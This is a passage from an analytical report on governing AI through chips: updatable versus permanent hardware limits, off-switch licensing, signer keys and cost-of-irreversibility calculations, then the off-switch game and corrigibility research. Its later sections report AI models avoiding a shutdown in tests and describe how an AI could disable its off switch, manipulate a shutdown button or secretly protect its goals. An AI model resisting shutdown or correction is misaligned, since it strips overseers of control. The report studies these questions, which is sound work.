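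Raising k, the number of signatures needed to change a rule, makes the rule safer from theft but harder to correct. A thief needs k keys to install a false rule, but if n − k + 1 signers refuse to sign or lose their keys, nobody can change the rule. With five signers and k = 3, three stolen keys are enough to install a false rule, and three lost keys freeze the existing one. With k = 5, a thief needs all five keys, but a single lost key makes the rule permanent.

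Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures to replace the whole system than to adjust a number within a set range. On the capped chip, three of the five signers might be enough to move the ceiling within that range, while a new method of counting would need four.

Operators also have to install the update, and owners of servers and game consoles often delay or avoid doing so. The third part of the report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), therefore proposes that each update expire after a fixed period, such as three months. A chip with expired firmware would lock until its owner installed a newer version. The first versions might last only a month, so that operators get fixes for early mistakes quickly.

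Expiry creates a new danger, because every chip would stop if the signers could not agree on the next update. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, every signer (probably a major country or group of countries) must approve a new rule, but a majority can renew the current one. If talks broke down, the chips would keep working under the old rule. But if that rule were bad, a single country that benefited from it could prevent the others from correcting it.

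### Changing the procedure itself

An update can also change the processor's rules for accepting later updates, for instance by adding a signer or raising k. Dalrymple (2025) calls this "a quorum to change the quorum" in the talk *flexHEG*. One government or a small group could therefore start the system and admit other countries later without making new chips.

The signers could also use this flexibility to remove a member or give themselves more power. Dalrymple wants updates to be able to permanently rule out certain future policies, so that the signers can make promises they cannot break, such as never to make chips report their location.

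Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, doubt that early versions could do this. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a processor to apply them, and a permanent bottom layer of firmware would have to enforce the definitions. They think it would be quite difficult to get that layer exactly right on the first attempt. Like any other permanent rule, a permanent limit on future rules could block a repair that everybody wanted if it were badly worded.

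A simpler restriction is a ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. The designers could build one by making updates optional, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit a world in which governments had banned most large AI jobs after a serious incident, then allowed particular kinds as they proved safe. But if one of those kinds later turned out to be dangerous, the signers could not ban it again.

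### Updates every ten minutes

Dalrymple suggests that the policy should be updatable "like every 10 minutes maybe", so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. The chips could receive signed rules by broadcast, over a connection that lets data in but not out. This would allow updates even in a data centre that keeps its AI systems cut off from the internet.

Under a three-month expiry, an operator could keep using an old rule for weeks after the signers had replaced it. With a ten-minute expiry, that delay would almost disappear. But a mistaken rule could also reach every chip within ten minutes, leaving no time for the staged releases that phone makers use to catch faults. The signers could withdraw it just as fast if they noticed the mistake and agreed on what to do.

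Several governments would rarely agree within ten minutes, so fast delivery would be most useful for decisions they had prepared in advance. For example, they could test a much lower ceiling on a few chips and keep it ready for an emergency.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes a chip that checks only whether somebody has authorised it to keep working. The chip contains no rule about what people may compute.

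Petrie proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout an AI chip. Each controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

Each block produces a random number and sends it to the issuer of the licences, usually through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which then falls by one with every operation:

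new allowance = old allowance + operations licensed − operations performed

When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie chose a switch that turns the chip off by default because an owner could prevent an "off" signal from reaching the chip.

The blocks are permanent, and so are the issuer's public keys, because they are stored in mask ROM. Only the allowance expires. Petrie leaves open who should issue licences and on what grounds, so the issuer could change its policy at any time without changing the chip.

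If the issuer wrongly refuses a licence, the chip stops when its allowance runs out, and the issuer can correct the mistake by granting one. If the issuer wrongly grants a licence, it cannot take back the operations it has already allowed. Short licences limit the damage but require the issuer to be very reliable. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, or two billion licences a day.

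If the issuer disappeared and nobody else had its private keys, every chip would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted copies of the keys in several places. A government or criminal group that captured the issuer could shut down chips whose owners it disliked and license chips that should not be running. To reduce this risk, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using different keys would limit how many chips a stolen key affected, but nobody could replace the matching public key on those chips.

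### The designs compared

The last column of the table describes a version of the capped chip on which both the counter and the ceiling are permanent.

| | FlexHEG with enforced rules | Embedded off-switch | Wholly fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is permanent | The enclosure, the guarantee processor's circuits and its first start-up code | The security blocks and the issuer's public keys | The rule and the mechanism that enforces it |
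| Who can change the rest | An agreed number of signers | The issuer, by granting or refusing licences | Nobody |
| How people correct an error | New firmware for a bad rule, new hardware for a flaw in the permanent part | A different decision on the next licence, new chips for a flaw in the blocks | New chips |
| How the design fails | The signers misuse their power or cannot agree, or somebody defeats the enclosure | The issuer abuses its power, or loses control of its keys | A faulty or outdated rule stays in force |

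FlexHEG and the off-switch both let a bad rule be corrected without new chips, but they give different powers to whoever is in charge. A FlexHEG rule would normally apply to every chip, and Dalrymple wants owners to be sure that only published policies can stop their work. The off-switch lets the issuer choose which customers may continue.

The designs also differ in what happens when nobody acts. Without licences, the off-switch stops the chip. FlexHEG's designers can choose whether the chip stops, keeps its old rule or falls back on a simpler one. A wholly fixed rule needs no action, so it would work the same way if its maker went bankrupt.

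### Power in the hands of the signers

The most serious political objection is that whoever controls the updates or licences can control a large part of the AI industry. Nvidia raised a similar concern when it compared kill switches with the Clipper chip. A government might begin by stopping dangerous training runs and later use the same system against a rival's companies.

Aarne and Petrie reply that requiring several major countries to approve each rule would make it hard for any one of them to abuse the system. They also want to keep such controls off personal devices. But each country would then have a veto. If one secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules, it could refuse to sign the update that repaired the flaw, while every other country would still have to obey. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even the possibility of this might lead important countries to reject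 the system.

Another protection is a baseline ruleset, restrictive rules that the chip falls back on when its firmware expires. It would always allow small jobs and perhaps some approved AI models, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Nobody could revoke these permissions, so a loophole in them could not be reliably repaired. For example, an AI model that seemed safe when the signers approved it might turn out years later to have a dangerous use.

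The signers would have much less power if the chips only verified what their owners did. A firmware mistake might then produce a false report that people could investigate, instead of halting the chip. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, because a country that caught another cheating could respond at once. Verification works less well against groups that do not fear punishment, such as terrorists. An owner could also make a binding commitment by choosing a rule that they cannot remove for a fixed period.

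### A flaw in the permanent part

The fixed part of either design could have a flaw, as the boot ROMs in iPhones and the Nintendo Switch did. If somebody found a way around the enclosure or the security blocks, revising the rules would not help, because the chip would no longer enforce them.

FlexHEG's designers want to publish the whole design so that experts from every participating country can search for mistakes. Dalrymple also argues that mathematical proof can eliminate exploitable bugs from software, citing a project that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. Dalrymple is less certain that anyone can fully protect hardware from physical attack, and the electrical attack on the Xbox One supports that caution.

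Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival countries could each supply a processor for the device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. They also expect inspections to remain necessary. These measures could catch a flaw that one country introduced on purpose, but each country's engineers might make the same mistake, or a harmless difference between the processors might lock the device.

The off-switch has a similar tradeoff. Thousands of identical blocks protect against damage to a few of them but share any error in their design. Petrie therefore suggests putting several different designs on each chip. Suppose there are m designs, the chip needs all of them to work, and each has an independent chance f of an error that wrongly stops it. Then

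chance that an error wrongly stops the chip = 1 − (1 − f)^m

If each design also has a chance g of an error that lets people use its part of the chip without a licence, and they need such an error in every design, then

chance that errors let people use the whole chip without a licence = g^m

Extra layers of protection can make a chip less reliable for people who follow the rules. With an invented figure of 5% for both f and g, going from one design to three lowers the chance of unlicensed use from 5% to about 0.01%, but raises the chance that an error wrongly stops the chip from 5% to about 14%. Testing before manufacture should find many of the errors that stop a chip, and Petrie expects the usual methods of checking chip components to reduce the risk of wrongful stops.

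### Stolen keys

A thief with enough FlexHEG keys could approve a rule that allowed everything. The remaining signers could recover if they still had enough keys to replace the list of signers before the thief did. Otherwise, the thief could replace the list and shut them out. The signers could reduce this risk by requiring more signatures to change the list than to change an ordinary rule.

No such contest can arise with the off-switch, because nobody can change the keys in its mask ROM. A thief who stole a key could not use it to shut out the real issuer, but the issuer could not cancel it either.

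### Heim's warning about premature deployment

Lennart Heim, who studies how governments could use computing power to govern AI, has warned against deploying hardware-enabled mechanisms too early. This matters most for the permanent parts, because officials might rely for years on a control that some operators had already defeated.

Supporters reply that waiting also has a drawback, because new hardware takes years to spread. O'Gara and colleagues argue that research cannot wait until the need is obvious, and should give governments tools they can later choose whether to use. Petrie and colleagues accept that the necessary trust in FlexHEG would not be justified until it had been widely used. They propose starting with simpler protections, such as locks, seals and cameras, in data centres that already need strong security. Engineers could find the major flaws there before governments required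 the design more widely.

This answers much of the objection to research and trials, but not the objection to an early legal requirement. FlexHEG also suits a gradual start better than the off-switch. A manufacturer could sell chips with a guarantee processor that enforced no rule until governments agreed on one. The off-switch needs a working issuer from the first sale, because its blocks start with no allowance.

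### How close the designs are to use

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo seeking researchers and funders, set a goal of building convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the components' technological readiness between 2 (little more than a concept) and 6 (demonstrated in realistic conditions) on a nine-point scale, and aimed to bring them all to at least 7. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measured a chip's power use, which is only a small part of the full system.

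They estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI work:

shortest time = 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

longest time = 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

If manufacturers started in December 2026, the new chips would take over between about August 2030 and late 2034. The off-switch would also need new chips, so it would face similar delays. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster but probably less secure. Petrie and Aarne thought a seal that reveals tampering could be ready in one to three years.

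### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act is much closer to taking effect and much less ambitious. It is meant to detect AI chips that have been smuggled to countries where the US does not allow them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that helps verify whether they have been diverted.

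The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections, so the Department could comply without requiring anything permanent in a chip. It could also correct a poor choice by changing its requirements. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the deadlines are too long and that operators could prepare for inspections unless they were random or announced at very short notice. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, the bill's sponsor, that the tracking was technically feasible.

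Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. In July, Chow reported a move to add three export-control measures to the defence bill (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The Chip Security Act appears to be one of them. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the defence bill's text could appear within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Chip Security Act was not yet law. If it passes in December with the March deadline unchanged, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

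## Calculating the cost of an irreversible choice

Whether to make the capped chip's ceiling permanent depends on the risk that the ceiling is wrong and the risk that somebody would misuse the power to change it. A short calculation shows how these risks trade off, using only invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones for an AI chip.

### The break-even point

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ceiling is wrong, and that a wrong ceiling does 10 units of harm a year, for example by halting useful work. The chip lasts eight years. If the ceiling is permanent, then

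expected cost = 0.2 × 10 × 8 = 16

If the maker can correct the ceiling, and does so after two years, a wrong ceiling costs only 0.2 × 10 × 2 = 4. But somebody might hijack the update route and remove the limit, by stealing the signing keys or forcing the maker to use them. Let q be the chance of this over the chip's life, and suppose it would do 100 units of harm. Then

expected cost = 4 + 100q

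The two costs are equal when q, the chance of a hijacking, is 0.12. The updatable ceiling is better below that value, and the permanent one is better above it.

A 12% chance over eight years is only about 1.6% a year. If each of the four routes to removal considered earlier had a 1% chance a year, q would be about 27.5%. The updatable ceiling would then cost 31.5, almost twice as much as the permanent one.

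However, permanent hardware can fail too, as the boot ROMs in iPhones and the Switch did. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the permanent version has an implementation flaw that lets operators ignore the ceiling, and that this failure also has a cost of 100. This adds 5 to the permanent version's expected cost, bringing it to 21, and raises the break-even point to 17%.

Owners can also replace a chip with a bad ceiling. If a replacement after two years costs 30, it is worth buying, because it avoids six more years of harm at 10 a year. The permanent version then costs

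0.2 × (10 × 2 + 30) + 0.05 × 100 = 15

and the break-even point falls to 11%. This assumes that owners replace chips only when the ceiling is wrong, and that operators who find the implementation flaw do their damage anyway.

| What the calculation includes | Cost of the permanent ceiling | Cost of the updatable ceiling | Equal when q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong ceiling | 16 | 4 + 100q | 0.12 |
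| A wrong ceiling and an unfixable flaw | 21 | 4 + 100q | 0.17 |
| Both, with replacement after two years | 15 | 4 + 100q | 0.11 |

Without replacement, the general formula is

break-even q = p × h × (T − t) / L + f

Here p is the chance that the ceiling is wrong, h is the yearly harm if it is, T is the chip's life, t is the time until the correction, L is the loss if the limit fails completely, and f is the chance of an unfixable flaw. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even point is 6.2%. If L is 10,000, it is 5.1%, barely above f. So if the possible loss is catastrophic, the yearly harm from a badly chosen ceiling hardly affects the answer, and the better version is the one whose limit is less likely to fail.

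### What the calculation leaves out

Applying the 5% chance of an unfixable flaw only to the permanent version biases the comparison against it, because updatable chips also have a permanent part, such as the code that checks signatures. If that part had the same chance of an equally costly flaw, the two risks would cancel out and the break-even point would return to 12%.

The calculation also assumes that every chip gets the correction. If operators installed it on only half of them, the loss from a wrong ceiling would be 10 units instead of 4, and the break-even point, ignoring flaws, would drop to 6%. Operators would be most likely to avoid a correction that lowered the ceiling, and a ceiling left too high could cause a loss much greater than 10 units a year if it let somebody train a dangerous AI system.

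The calculation leaves out some factors that favour updating. It puts the chance that a ceiling is wrong at 20% throughout, although a ceiling is more likely to be wrong in its eighth year than in its first. It also assumes that a permanent lock without a known flaw lasts eight years, while the locks on game consoles have lasted from about one year to more than twelve.

The calculation also leaves out two considerations that favour permanence. Rivals may find it easier to trust a limit that nobody can lift, and a maker who tries to correct a bad ceiling could replace it with another bad one.

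Adding up the losses hides who bears them. Operators lose money when a low limit halts their work, while the public bears most of the danger if somebody removes it, so an operator and a regulator could agree on every probability and still disagree about L.

### The value of waiting

The maker could also sell chips with an updatable ceiling and make it permanent later, for instance by blowing a fuse. Economists have studied this kind of delay since 1974, when two papers examined irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, development is irreversible, so only preserving the land now leaves the choice open for later.

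The same reasoning applies to the capped chip. Suppose that making the ceiling permanent today gains 10 if the ceiling is right and loses 30 if it is wrong, again with a 20% chance of being wrong:

value of fixing now = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

This is positive, so if the maker had to choose today between fixing the ceiling and never fixing it, fixing it would be better. But suppose that waiting a year costs c and reveals whether the ceiling is right. The maker would then fix a good ceiling and gain 10, or drop a bad one and lose nothing:

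value of waiting = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − c = 8 − c

Waiting is better whenever c is less than 6.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general rule. If F is the value of fixing the ceiling, N is the value of leaving it open and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true, then

gain from learning first = E[max(F, N)] − max(E[F], E[N])

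The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the answer, which is 8 here. The second is the best average result of choosing beforehand, which is 2. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on risk aversion. Analysts who only compare averages leave out this difference, and Fisher admits he has done so too.

If the maker learns nothing by waiting, this gain is zero. The maker would face the same choice a year later and would have lost c to the delay, so it would be better to fix the rules in hardware now.

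Real trials fall in between. If a year's trial has a chance d of exposing a bad ceiling and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 2 + 6d − c, so waiting is better when c is less than 6d. A trial could show fairly quickly that the counter misses some operations or that the ceiling halts weather forecasts. It would show much less about whether the ceiling will still make sense in eight years, so d would be low for that kind of mistake.

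Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes this problem for climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the warming that happens while governments gather evidence may also be impossible to reverse. If AI chips have no ceiling during the trial, somebody might train a dangerous AI system and copy it elsewhere. A 7% chance of losing 100 this way would raise c to 7, and making the ceiling permanent at once would be better. An updatable ceiling during the trial would lower c, because the main remaining risk would be that somebody hijacked the ceiling before it became permanent.

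The gain from waiting may be small in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which this gain mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of value, such as how much the forests benefit other countries. For AI chips, a better estimate of L might likewise change the decision more than carefully calculating the gain from waiting.

The 1974 results also hold only for all-or-nothing decisions, or when benefits rise in proportion to the amount invested, as Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. For other decisions that are a matter of degree, Narain and colleagues argue that the prospect of learning still favours flexibility in most cases, while earlier economists found more exceptions. Making the ceiling permanent is all or nothing, but deciding how wide a range to leave open for later changes is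 a matter of degree.

### The off-switch game

An AI system faces a similar choice when it can act at once or check with a person first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version with a human and a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

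Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth something between −40 and 60 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0:

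value of asking = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Asking is better by 8. As in the decision about the ceiling, the gain comes from learning first, but here the information comes from Alice's answer instead of the trial. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by leaving the switch alone, and does better if the plan might turn out either good or bad.

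The capped chip has no goals, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But its ceiling is based on a guess about what people will want over the next eight years, and making that ceiling permanent is like booking the hotel without asking. The update authority plays Alice's role because it can stop a plan that has turned out badly.

The result depends on Alice answering correctly. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the booking is worth. Asking is then worth 18 − 26e, which is better than booking at once unless she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. But if Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so he should stop asking if Alice is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. If Rob is certain of his judgement, he has no reason to defer to Alice unless she never makes a mistake.

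Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot loses nothing by asking and that the human is its only source of information about the goal. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide what to do.

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files but does not know which operating system the user has. The user knows the system but cannot tell which one the code suits. If the assistant always asks, the best average result is 1. If it runs the older, safer type of code without asking and asks only about the newer type, the average is 1.75. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without permission, even though the user makes no mistakes. Garber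 and colleagues also find that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

Neth adds that an AI might avoid learning altogether if its decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcome, because asking could produce a misleading answer. Neth therefore concludes that uncertainty about human preferences does not guarantee that an AI will allow itself to be switched off.

### Corrigibility

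All these versions of the game assume that the AI is trying to do what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such an AI a difficult open problem. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues start instead from the possibility that the AI's goal is wrong. They think programmers are unlikely to specify a complex goal perfectly on the first try, so they want the goal to be correctable. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction.

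Soares and colleagues do not think uncertainty is enough. Suppose programmers build an AI to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and expect to steer it by telling it when they are unhappy. The AI might investigate which drugs make people most satisfied, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from giving people those drugs. It would be uncertain how to satisfy people, but not about the mistaken goal.

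The test case is an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should pursue its normal goal until somebody presses the button, then shut down. It should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor cause them to, and any new AI systems it builds should also shut down when it is pressed.

Simple rewards do not achieve this. If the AI expects 10 units from carrying on and 4 from shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. A method called utility indifference pays the AI the difference:

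compensation = expected value if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down

In the first case this is 10 − 4 = 6, so the AI expects 10 either way and has no reason to give up anything to influence the decision.

Soares and colleagues found two serious problems with this method. The AI would not give up even a tiny amount of value to make the machines it builds obey the button, and it could gain by pressing the button after bad news. Suppose a coin toss will give the AI 10 for heads and 0 for tails, an average of 5. If the AI builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The compensation for being shut down then rises to 10, so the AI expects 10 whichever way the coin lands.

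In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no method that met all five requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a method that meets four of them for any goal, and an extension for the requirement about new AI systems.

It is unclear how strongly real AI systems would resist correction. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the main theoretical arguments need extra assumptions to show that an AI about to cause a catastrophe would ignore a request to stop. Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.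 In a separate test of three models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply. Better instructions solved most of the problem in these tests, but nothing important was at stake.

Researchers also disagree about how training affects an AI's willingness to accept correction. Paul Christiano argues that an AI trained to accept correction will tend to become more corrigible, while others worry that training could produce an AI that secretly protects its goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts these views and finds no result that settles the question.

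The case for keeping the power to correct an AI does not depend on whether the AI would resist correction, because designers make mistakes either way. Young's argument that every definition of harm is incomplete also supports keeping that power. If a faulty rule is permanently in the hardware, designers cannot change it even if the AI cooperates fully.

Soares and colleagues also argue against relying on permanent limits alone. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an AI more intelligent than its designers might get around limits they had thought were solid. A permanent limit could still be useful as a second line of defence, but its designers would have to expect it to fail at some point.

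### The power to correct and the power to corrupt

The main reply from people who favour permanent rules is that anyone who can correct a system can also corrupt it. By definition, a corrigible AI accepts whatever its creators regard as a correction, even if they are mistaken or acting under pressure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not be able to switch a machine off. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. The toddler might stop the car for no good reason, but a thief or a corrupt official would misuse the switch when doing so helped them most.

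The hotel example can include such a person. Suppose there is a probability q that an impostor answers Rob instead of Alice, and always gives the answer that is worse for her. This has the same effect as Alice making mistakes, so Rob should still ask unless q is above 31%. But an impostor who can also give Rob new orders could do far more damage than booking an unwanted hotel. If the loss is 100, asking is worth

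18 × (1 − q) − 100q

and Rob should stop asking once q is above about 7%. The reply is therefore right that the power to correct can do more harm than good, but whether it does depends on how likely corruption is and how much damage it would do.

Requiring more signatures for an update, as FlexHEG can, makes a hijacking less likely but correction slower. In the calculation for the capped chip, the updatable ceiling costs 2t + 100q if a correction takes t years and the chance of a hijacking is q. An extra year's delay therefore adds as much to the cost as an extra 2 percentage points on q. Suppose that with a single signer the maker can correct the ceiling in two years, but q is 15%. The cost is 4 + 15 = 19, worse than the 16 for a permanent ceiling without flaws. If updates need three of five independent signers, a correction might take three years but q might fall to 5%. The cost is then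 6 + 5 = 11, and the updatable ceiling is better.
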